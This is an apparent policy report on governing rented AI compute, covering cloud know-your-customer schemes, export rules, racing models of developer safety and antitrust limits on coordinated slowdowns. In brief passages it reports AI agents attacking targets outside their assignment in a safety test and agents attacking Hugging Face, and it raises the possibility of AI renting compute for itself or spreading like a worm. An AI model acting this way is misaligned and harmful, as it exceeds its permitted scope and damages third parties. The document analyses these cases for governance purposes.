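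The GAIN AI Act would have regulated the sale of chips, which comes before the sale of compute. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported it, probably because they are also American buyers, with larger orders and more cash than any newcomer. Chips that did not go to China could have gone to their data centres, and independent developers would still have depended on them for access.

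## Cloud providers as a checkpoint on dangerous training

Utility regulation and public compute are both meant to help developers get chips, whatever they plan to train. But some of the largest models can now do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. Other researchers and lawmakers therefore want cloud companies to check their biggest customers, much as a bank checks who is opening an account.

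### Why compute is a good place to check

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*). This was OpenAI's own judgement, but outside testing supports it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

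Most of what goes into a frontier model is hard to control. Ideas spread through papers and departing staff, and anyone can copy data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to control for four reasons: large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from a particular buyer, regulators can count chips and operations, and only a few companies supply the chips. Competition authorities worry about this kind of concentration, but a checkpoint is much easier to run at three hyperscalers and a handful of specialist AI clouds than at a thousand small sellers.

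Renting out compute also gives more control over its use than selling chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a seller cannot recall an exported chip or limit what the buyer does with it. A cloud company knows how much compute each customer is using and can cut off access at any time.

A checkpoint based on compute can miss dangerous models because the amount of compute used in training doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.25×10^25 in two years. Developers can also get a capable model with less compute by training it on the output of a stronger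 one (distillation) or by stealing a finished model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives both as reasons why China is probably closer to the United States in AI capability than in compute.

Small specialised models can be a concern too. The 2023 US executive order on AI set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The amount of compute is therefore most useful for choosing which developers to examine. A run the size of the independent developer's might produce a harmless model, and a regulator would have to test the model to find out.

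### What the cloud company would do

Egan and Heim model their scheme on banking. The government would set a compute threshold, and cloud companies would have to identify customers who exceed it, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile the government had written. The government could also tell them to refuse particular customers. The Commerce Department would run the scheme with advice from industry, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules. Egan and Heim also want cloud companies to confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent computing power for itself.

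Heim and colleagues later gave the cloud company a wider role, with four functions. For the independent developer, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Securing systems: the cloud company protects its buildings and networks so that nobody can steal the developer's model. A thief who gets a finished model has no need to pass any check on training.
2. Keeping records: it logs who the developer is and how much compute it uses. If the model later causes harm, investigators can trace it.
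3. Verifying claims: it checks the developer's identity and compares what the developer has told the regulator with how it is using the hardware. A developer that had reported a run of 9×10^25 FLOP but was using 347 million chip-hours would have some explaining to do.
4. Enforcing rules: if the law requires a licence and the developer has none, the cloud company refuses or cuts off its compute. It could also shut down a finished model that was spreading like a computer worm.

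Cloud providers can perform the fourth function only if there is a rule to enforce. American developers currently need no licence to train a model, so their cloud providers would have little to do beyond keeping records and comparing them with the developers' reports. Heim and colleagues present their plan as a supplement to rules for developers, not a replacement.

Governments already use airlines and banks as checkpoints. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records to help prevent money laundering. Airlines can check names against a list, but cloud companies would have no such list for dangerous training runs. Officials also have much less experience recognizing suspicious training runs than suspicious payments.

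### What chip-hours reveal

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that they can convert chip-hours into operations. At the speed and utilisation assumed for the independent developer, one chip-hour is 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 utilisation = 1.44×10^18 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is therefore about 69 million chip-hours, or $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

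A customer's cloud bill shows the number of hours and usually the type of chip, but not the utilisation. A customer that has used 50 million H100 hours has done 7.2×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.08×10^26 at 60%, so the same bill could fall on either side of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. A regulator could instead set the trigger by assuming that chips run at peak speed. At 100% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100 hours with 16-bit numbers, so that trigger would miss few large runs but would catch many customers well below the threshold.

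A bill also doesn't show what the chips were doing. Fifty million hours could be one training run, hundreds of small ones, or a chatbot answering its users. Technical data on how the hardware is used can help tell these apart, since chips in a large training run exchange results steadily for weeks, while a chatbot's workload rises and falls with demand.

Neither kind of data shows whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a chip is processing it, will eventually let developers prove facts like this without revealing their code, but they think this needs more research. Until then, cloud providers can use the data to detect a large training run but not to determine whether it is dangerous.

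A provider relying on bills would also detect a large run only after it had started. On 100,000 chips, the independent developer would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day and 10^26 after 29 days, a fifth of the way through its run. The contract is a better trigger because the provider can use it to estimate the run's size before training starts. A reservation of 100,000 chips for 145 days implies about 347 million chip-hours.

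### Thresholds in EU and state law

Laws in Europe, California and New York already include compute thresholds. The chip-hours and rental costs below use the same assumptions as before.

| Law | Threshold | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $17 million | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
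| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $174 million | Publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $174 million | Broadly similar to California's |

The independent developer's run would use 50 times as much compute as the European threshold and five times as much as the American ones. But California would not require the developer to publish a safety framework if it had little revenue, even if it had $870 million to spend on one run.

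In Europe, a model above the threshold is only presumed to pose the risks the law is concerned with. Its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Egan and Heim also want governments to revise thresholds regularly. A fixed threshold covers more developers each year as chips get cheaper, while more efficient training lets a dangerous model fall below it.

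All three laws put their duties on the developer, which measures its own compute, and none requires the cloud company to check that measurement. The cloud company's records could help a regulator that doubted a developer's figures, but the regulator would need the power to obtain them.

The US export rule of November 2026 bases its threshold on how much computing power a customer has at one time, rather than how much it uses in total. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would do about 9.5×10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. This kind of limit is easier to apply because a cloud company can count chips before it hands them over. It also covers customers who only run finished models, which a training threshold would not.

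### American attempts to require checks

The US government has tried several times to put checks on rented compute, mostly to keep it from China. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and report foreign customers that trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The department never issued a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. In June 2026 American cloud companies still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share such information with the government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

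The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was broader. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes its aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that met security conditions. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and controlled exports of the weights of finished models. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but the new administration announced that month that it would withdraw the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

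Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them. A 2023 rule had barred exports to third countries for any entity headquartered in China, but did not expressly address renting out the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia and its neighbours then became among the largest importers of American AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, but warns that the numbers are only illustrative.

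The November 2026 rule introduces a form of know-your-customer check through the chip supply. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including their ownership. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale. Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to get a licence. These duties cover ownership and destination, so a French or American developer could train a model as capable as Astra at the same data centre without triggering any of them.

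The rule may also leave out data centres inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. On ChinaTalk's reading, a Chinese company could therefore still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the agency to clarify this.

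The agency's legal authority is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. But the agency now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, including those where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. Enforcement is also in doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

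The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority by treating remote access as an export, and would cover data centres in the United States as well as abroad. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

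The AI Overwatch Act may pass before the Remote Access Security Act. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The three included the AI Overwatch Act but not the Remote Access Security Act. The updated text of the AI Overwatch Act would ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

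The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is much milder. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to American adversaries are misusing their services. Its sponsors argue that current law stops companies from disclosing customers' records to the government. One sponsor, John Moolenaar, said the bill would require identity checks, but IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the reports as voluntary. The bill does not appear to have become law.

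### The dispute over controlling rented compute

Six months before the November rule, Tan (2026) set out the arguments over restricting Chinese access to cloud compute in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The main argument for restrictions is that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a chip to a Chinese company but allow the company to rent the same chip over the internet. Supporters add that renting helps Chinese developers compete with American ones, and that China has less reason to bargain for licences to buy chips if it can rent better ones.

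The case against controls is partly about timing. Tan notes that a sudden cut in compute can be used only once, and that using it early would encourage China to make its own chips sooner. China could also retaliate. When the United States widened its export controls in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. China also makes 93% of the world's supply of the type of magnet that American defence companies need.

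Some critics doubt that individual renters have enough chips to matter. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, far too few to train a new frontier model. That example is now out of date. ChinaTalk reports that in early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a planned five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent, a cluster as large as the independent developer's.

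Another argument against restricting rentals is that American intelligence agencies can learn from them, because surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. It may be small, since Tan also suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres outside the United States because those are harder for the American government to monitor.

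By a rough estimate from ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would delay growth in the country's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The result depends heavily on enforcement and on how broadly officials interpret the exemption for recommender systems. Even a successful rule would only delay China's access to a capability by months, not prevent it permanently. That delay might be worthwhile if governments used the time to prepare.

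### Privacy, cost and coverage

Customers may object to having their cloud company watch them. Heim and colleagues reply that the basic checks need little beyond the billing and technical data that providers already collect, and that a high threshold would leave nearly all customers unaffected. This is convincing for identity checks and totals of chip-hours, but less so for closer verification, because the cloud company may compete with the customer. An outside inspector would be a safer choice for confirming a safety test, since a hyperscaler that inspected a customer's code could learn how to improve its own model.

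The cost of checks depends mostly on the threshold. Suppose a thorough check of one customer costs $1 million, a deliberately high figure. That is about 0.6% of the $174 million bill for a customer renting enough chips to reach 10^26 FLOP, but 6% of the $16 million bill for one renting 750 H100s for a year. A low threshold also creates more work for the government. Tan cites official assessments that the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips. According to ChinaTalk, the agency expects the November rule to add about a hundred licence applications a year.

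Some customers will try to evade any threshold, and Egan and Heim want cloud companies to work together to detect them. This raises a competition law problem, because companies that exchange information about who is buying how much compute could also use it to coordinate prices or divide up customers. Egan and Heim therefore ask the government to publish guidance on what companies may share. It would probably be safer for each company to report to the government, which could match the records.

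A strict American scheme could drive customers to foreign clouds. The United States can partly counter this because most foreign clouds rely on chips made with American technology, and the November rule uses that dependence to impose checks abroad. Tan warns that foreign data centres may respond by buying Chinese chips. Few can do so yet, because China has very few AI chips to export, but the threat will grow as production increases. Over the longer term, the scheme depends on other governments wanting it too.

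More efficient training is harder to address. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a regulator would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to an eighth of that within two years to keep covering the same ability. Compute at the new threshold would cost about $22 million at current prices, which many more companies can afford. Checks at that level would cost more in total and catch more harmless projects.

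The first developer to reach a new ability usually needs far more compute than those who follow. Monitoring the largest training runs can therefore give governments early warning, which Egan and Heim list among the main benefits of their scheme. The warning helps only if officials can test the resulting model and act on the results before others build similar models with less compute.

A checkpoint for rented compute would not cover developers that own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these developers. But a company that trains on its own chips would be keeping records on itself, so a regulator would need to inspect those records.

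## Whether wider access to training compute raises or lowers risk

Access rules are meant to create more large customers, and checking those customers is harder when there are more of them. A broader objection is that access rules could make AI more dangerous. The argument is that easier or cheaper access to compute lets more companies train frontier models. Each new developer adds another chance of a serious failure, the extra competition pushes all developers to spend less on safety, and regulation cannot make up for this. If every step holds, a hyperscaler that turns away an independent developer benefits the public, whatever its motive.

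### Whether access rules add developers

A right to rent a cluster at the market price would help only companies that can raise about $870 million. When every large cluster is full, an independent developer using this right would displace another customer rather than add a training run, so the change in risk would depend on whether the developer takes more care than that customer.

Lower prices and new clusters would do more to increase the number of developers. At half the assumed price, the run would cost about $435 million, so more companies could afford it. But matching an older frontier model already gets cheaper every year, so access rules would mostly affect who reaches a new level of capability early and how many companies get there at about the same time.

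### More developers, more chances of failure

Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of causing a serious failure over some period. The chance of at least one failure is then 5.9% with three developers (1 − 0.98^3) and 18.3% with ten (1 − 0.98^10).

The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Assumption | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 5.9% | 18.3% |
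| Half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 2% | 2% |
| Independent, but competition among ten doubles each one's risk to 4% | 5.9% | 33.5% |
| Independent, but each of the ten cuts its risk to 0.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% |

Developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and train their models in similar ways, so some of their risk is surely shared. A flaw that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. If so, each added developer raises the chance of a failure by less than it would if their risks were independent, although several might fail at once.

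The effect of wider access on risk depends mostly on how developers respond to competition. If the number of developers grows from three to ten and each takes twice as much risk as before, total risk rises far more than it would from the added developers alone. Total risk stays about the same if each developer instead takes just under a third as much risk as before. Two formal models examine how developers respond to competition.

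### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

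A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds another team's success as much as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each chooses the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose.

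Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a successful competitor is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

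*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, if there are two teams, both take full precautions. If there are five, they choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. The next table gives the formulas' results for the other cases, still with *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
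| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More competing teams usually mean more danger, but not when capability strongly affects who wins and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

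Frontier developers publish test scores and try out one another's models, so the bottom row is probably closest to the real industry. In that row, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. A newcomer far behind the leader does not affect that level, but one that catches up reduces it to zero. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about access that helps developers catch up with the leader than about access in general.

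The model has serious limits as a guide to policy. It treats capability as a matter of luck, so no team can buy more of it and the price of compute has no effect. It includes no regulator. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on an internal OpenAI research model that was still in testing. The percentages depend on invented values of µ and *e*, so only their direction is meaningful.

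### When cheaper compute makes developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the price of compute into the race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The most important term is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Safety is the odds against a disaster, so a value of 49 means 49 to 1, or a 2% risk. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize, a disaster causes every developer a loss, and each developer pays for the compute it uses.

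Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price cut leads a developer to double its compute for both purposes. This multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, the odds improve from 49 to about 58, and the risk falls from 2% to 1.7%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to about 41, and the risk rises to 2.4%.

This calculation holds the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers in the full model can change it. Jensen and colleagues still found the same threshold in that model. When developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

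No one seems to have measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off is probably more likely, but they also cite a study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. Self-driving cars are their example of a product with little or no trade-off, because few people would buy an unsafe one. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made much the same argument about AI, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. The argument is strongest where the customer bears the harm. Hugging Face was not a customer in the test that led to the attack on it, so market pressure would not have protected it.

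A price can also differ between developers. Cloud companies already give favoured partners cheaper compute, which in the model is a subsidy.

| Who gets the subsidy | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| One developer, with a very large subsidy | Risk falls towards zero, because nobody else can compete |
| The developer that is better at producing performance | Safer than subsidising its competitor if θ is high; less safe if θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster |
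| A developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does | Safer than subsidising the competitor, if only the winner can cause a disaster |
| A developer that thinks safety is only somewhat harder to achieve | Can reduce safety |
| A developer that expects a disaster to cost it more | Often less safe than subsidising its competitor |

Subsidising the more careful developer can increase risk because it puts the reckless one behind. A reckless developer that is behind will cut safety much more than a careful one would in the same position, and the careful developer may be unable to compensate for those cuts. In one of the examples with a steep trade-off, the best option was to subsidise no one.

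These results don't settle whether the independent developer should get its cluster. The number of developers in the model is fixed, so it cannot show what happens when cheaper compute attracts a new one. Jensen and colleagues also did not prove their claims, but solved the model by computer for many sets of numbers and kept the claims that held in every case they tried. The prize for winning is also fixed, so a subsidised leader gains nothing from building a stronger system once its competitors have fallen behind, whereas a real company would earn more from a better system.

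Other models of the race make different assumptions. Emery-Xu and two co-authors found in 2022, in work that Jensen and colleagues summarise, that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when the race is very hostile and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win. This contradicts the "curse" of information in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Stafford and Trager found that a leader who is comfortably ahead may share technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out. Because the results depend on the assumptions, none of these models is a good basis for a general rule that compute should be expensive or hard to get.

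### Whether regulation can offset the risk

Regulation may be able to offset the danger of having more developers. In the earlier arithmetic, ten developers are no riskier than three if rules cut each one's risk from 2% to 0.6%. In a 2021 study described by Jensen and colleagues, Han and colleagues found that taxing unsafe development and subsidising safe development can both reduce risk, though taxes can also suppress useful innovation.

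As of 2026, American law does not require developers to have a licence to train a model. Inspecting ten developers takes more skilled people than inspecting three, and few people outside the companies have those skills. Compute can become available much faster than a government can hire inspectors, so it matters whether governments widen access before or after hiring them.

### The danger of having few developers

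Keeping compute scarce also has risks, because a company with a much more capable model than anyone else's can decide who benefits from it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, describes how Anthropic gave members of its Project Glasswing consortium exclusive access to the model Mythos Preview, which they used to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Restricting a model that can also help attackers may have been sensible, but it meant that one company chose which organisations could repair their systems first.

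Concentration also creates single points of failure. If one developer serves everybody and has a 2% chance of a serious fault, there is a 2% chance that everybody is affected. If ten developers each serve a tenth of users and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious fault, the expected number of people affected is the same. At least one fault is more likely, but it is almost impossible for everybody to be affected.

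Spreading compute among more developers reduces the risk from failures whose harm depends on how many people use the model, such as outages or bad advice, but raises it if a single model can harm people who never used it, for instance by spreading across the internet. Amodei, whose company competes at the frontier, expects the second kind of failure to become possible within a year.

Outside scrutiny is harder when there are few developers. Researchers can spot unusually poor safeguards more easily when they have several companies to compare. An employee who criticises one of only three possible employers has few other places to work. Governments also depend on the developers. According to aicentral, a US Commerce Department institute has evaluated frontier models more than 40 times, often before release, using access that the developers provided. A regulator that oversees only two developers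 may need both for access, advice and the government's own AI systems, which would make a dispute with either riskier than if it oversaw ten.

The largest developers are not necessarily the safest. OpenAI had far more money and experience than most newcomers when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A small developer might do worse, but regulators who reserve compute for the incumbents are assuming, without checking, that those companies are careful.

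The case for wider access is clearest for safety researchers outside these companies, who need chips to reproduce results, test whether safeguards withstand attack and study how models behave as they grow. Jensen and colleagues note that whoever supplies compute for safety cannot be sure the recipient won't use it to improve performance instead. Small allocations limit this problem. A thousand chips for 30 days would cost $1.8 million at the assumed price and provide about 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/480 of the independent developer's run. A dishonest recipient could use that to fine-tune a model, but not to train one at the frontier. Researchers who want to study the leading closed models also need access from the developer.

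### Slowing down together

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce the danger by merging or by agreeing to take more precautions than they would choose alone. Competition law restricts both, and these restrictions became a practical problem in 2026.

"Pacing the Frontier" was the title of a July 2026 letter, and that September Anthropic's chief executive used the phrase for a proposal of his own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a more capable swarm of agents could go wrong. He did not ask for a halt. He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work. The plan had three steps:

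1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Unlike the evaluators, the limits require an agreement between competitors, and they could cover the amount of training compute, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

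Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, under the "rule of reason". But a "naked" agreement to restrict output is illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it. A promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend.

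Lawyers disagree about how a court would classify a slowdown. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and are lawful as part of a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look at whether output falls, not what the companies intended.

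The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. A common safety standard among AI developers could likewise harm both competition and safety if nobody exceeded it.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and do not claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. The court would have to decide whether one executive's proposal and another's public approval amount to an agreement.

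An agreement among cloud companies would face similar problems. Suppose the three hyperscalers agreed that no customer could rent more than 10^26 FLOP for one training run. The independent developer could complete only a fifth of its run, and a court would notice that the companies limiting its supply also sell competing models or own shares in companies that do. One hyperscaler could adopt the limit alone, but the developer could then go to another cloud.

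### Requests for an exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI, which had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, did not think the talks needed a waiver.

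A much smaller proposal, from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which cites Bloomberg. As described, the bill would not allow a joint limit on training compute. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption is still in the pending bill. No exemption for pacing appears to have taken effect.

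Competition officials have been sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking barriers to entry, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. These critics have a point about incentives, since a slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. But it would also cost those companies revenue, and their motives do not determine whether the danger is real.

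Existing law leaves room for some cooperation. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC concluded that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

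A limit set by law would avoid most of this, because developers can obey a statute without agreeing with one another. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. A law would also bind developers that never joined a voluntary agreement. Its effect on the independent developer would depend on its design. A ceiling on the size of the largest runs would give that developer time to catch up, though the racing models suggest that developers may take fewer precautions when they are close to one another. A licence with high fixed costs would protect the companies already at the frontier.

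## Combining a duty to serve with a duty to screen

A government that required cloud companies both to serve developers and to screen them would have to decide which duty prevails when the two conflict. The decision is harder when the cloud company makes its own AI models, because it could call a competitor's training run dangerous in order to win the competitor's customers. The run could also be dangerous, and the developer could not tell from the refusal alone which was the real reason.

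### Refusal under today's contracts

American law imposes neither duty on a cloud company that rents chips to an American developer, so any such duty must come from their contract. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, used this freedom in January 2021 to cut off Parler, a social network that competed with Twitter. Three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, and it ended service the following night. Parler sued at once. Ten days later, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order AWS to restore service (*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021).

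Parler relied on a clause that gave it 30 days to fix a breach. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, and any breach gave it that right. AWS's acceptable use policy prohibited content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable". Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke the policy.

Parler also argued that safety was a pretext and that AWS wanted to help Twitter, whose users had posted content similar to that of Parler's users. The court found no evidence of an agreement between AWS and Twitter. It also noted that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have cut it off. An AWS executive had sworn that the company never discussed one customer with another, and Parler had not yet been able to demand internal documents.

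The independent developer would have a better comparison if a cloud company refused its training run as unsafe while training a similar model itself. The developer could ask whether the company's own division had met the same standard. It would still need internal documents to find out, which courts usually order companies to hand over months into a case.

Almost every hosting contract contains similar terms and lets the host judge whether a customer has broken them, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Goldman, a law professor, blames Parler for depending on a single supplier. Parler apparently found another host, but a developer that needs 100,000 linked chips may not be able to find one. Goldman also recalls that AT&T once secretly agreed to overlook a spammer's policy violations, then dropped the spammer when the agreement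 became public. A company that enforces its safety terms only when convenient can also use them to exclude a competitor.

Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025 shows how little a cloud company may know about what a customer does. On 6 August, the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store phone calls intercepted through mass surveillance of Palestinians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company decides what to offer its customers and that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft examined its own financial records, documents and messages but did not open the customer's files. It found evidence for parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, and disabled some of the unit's services. Smith acknowledged that the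 newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

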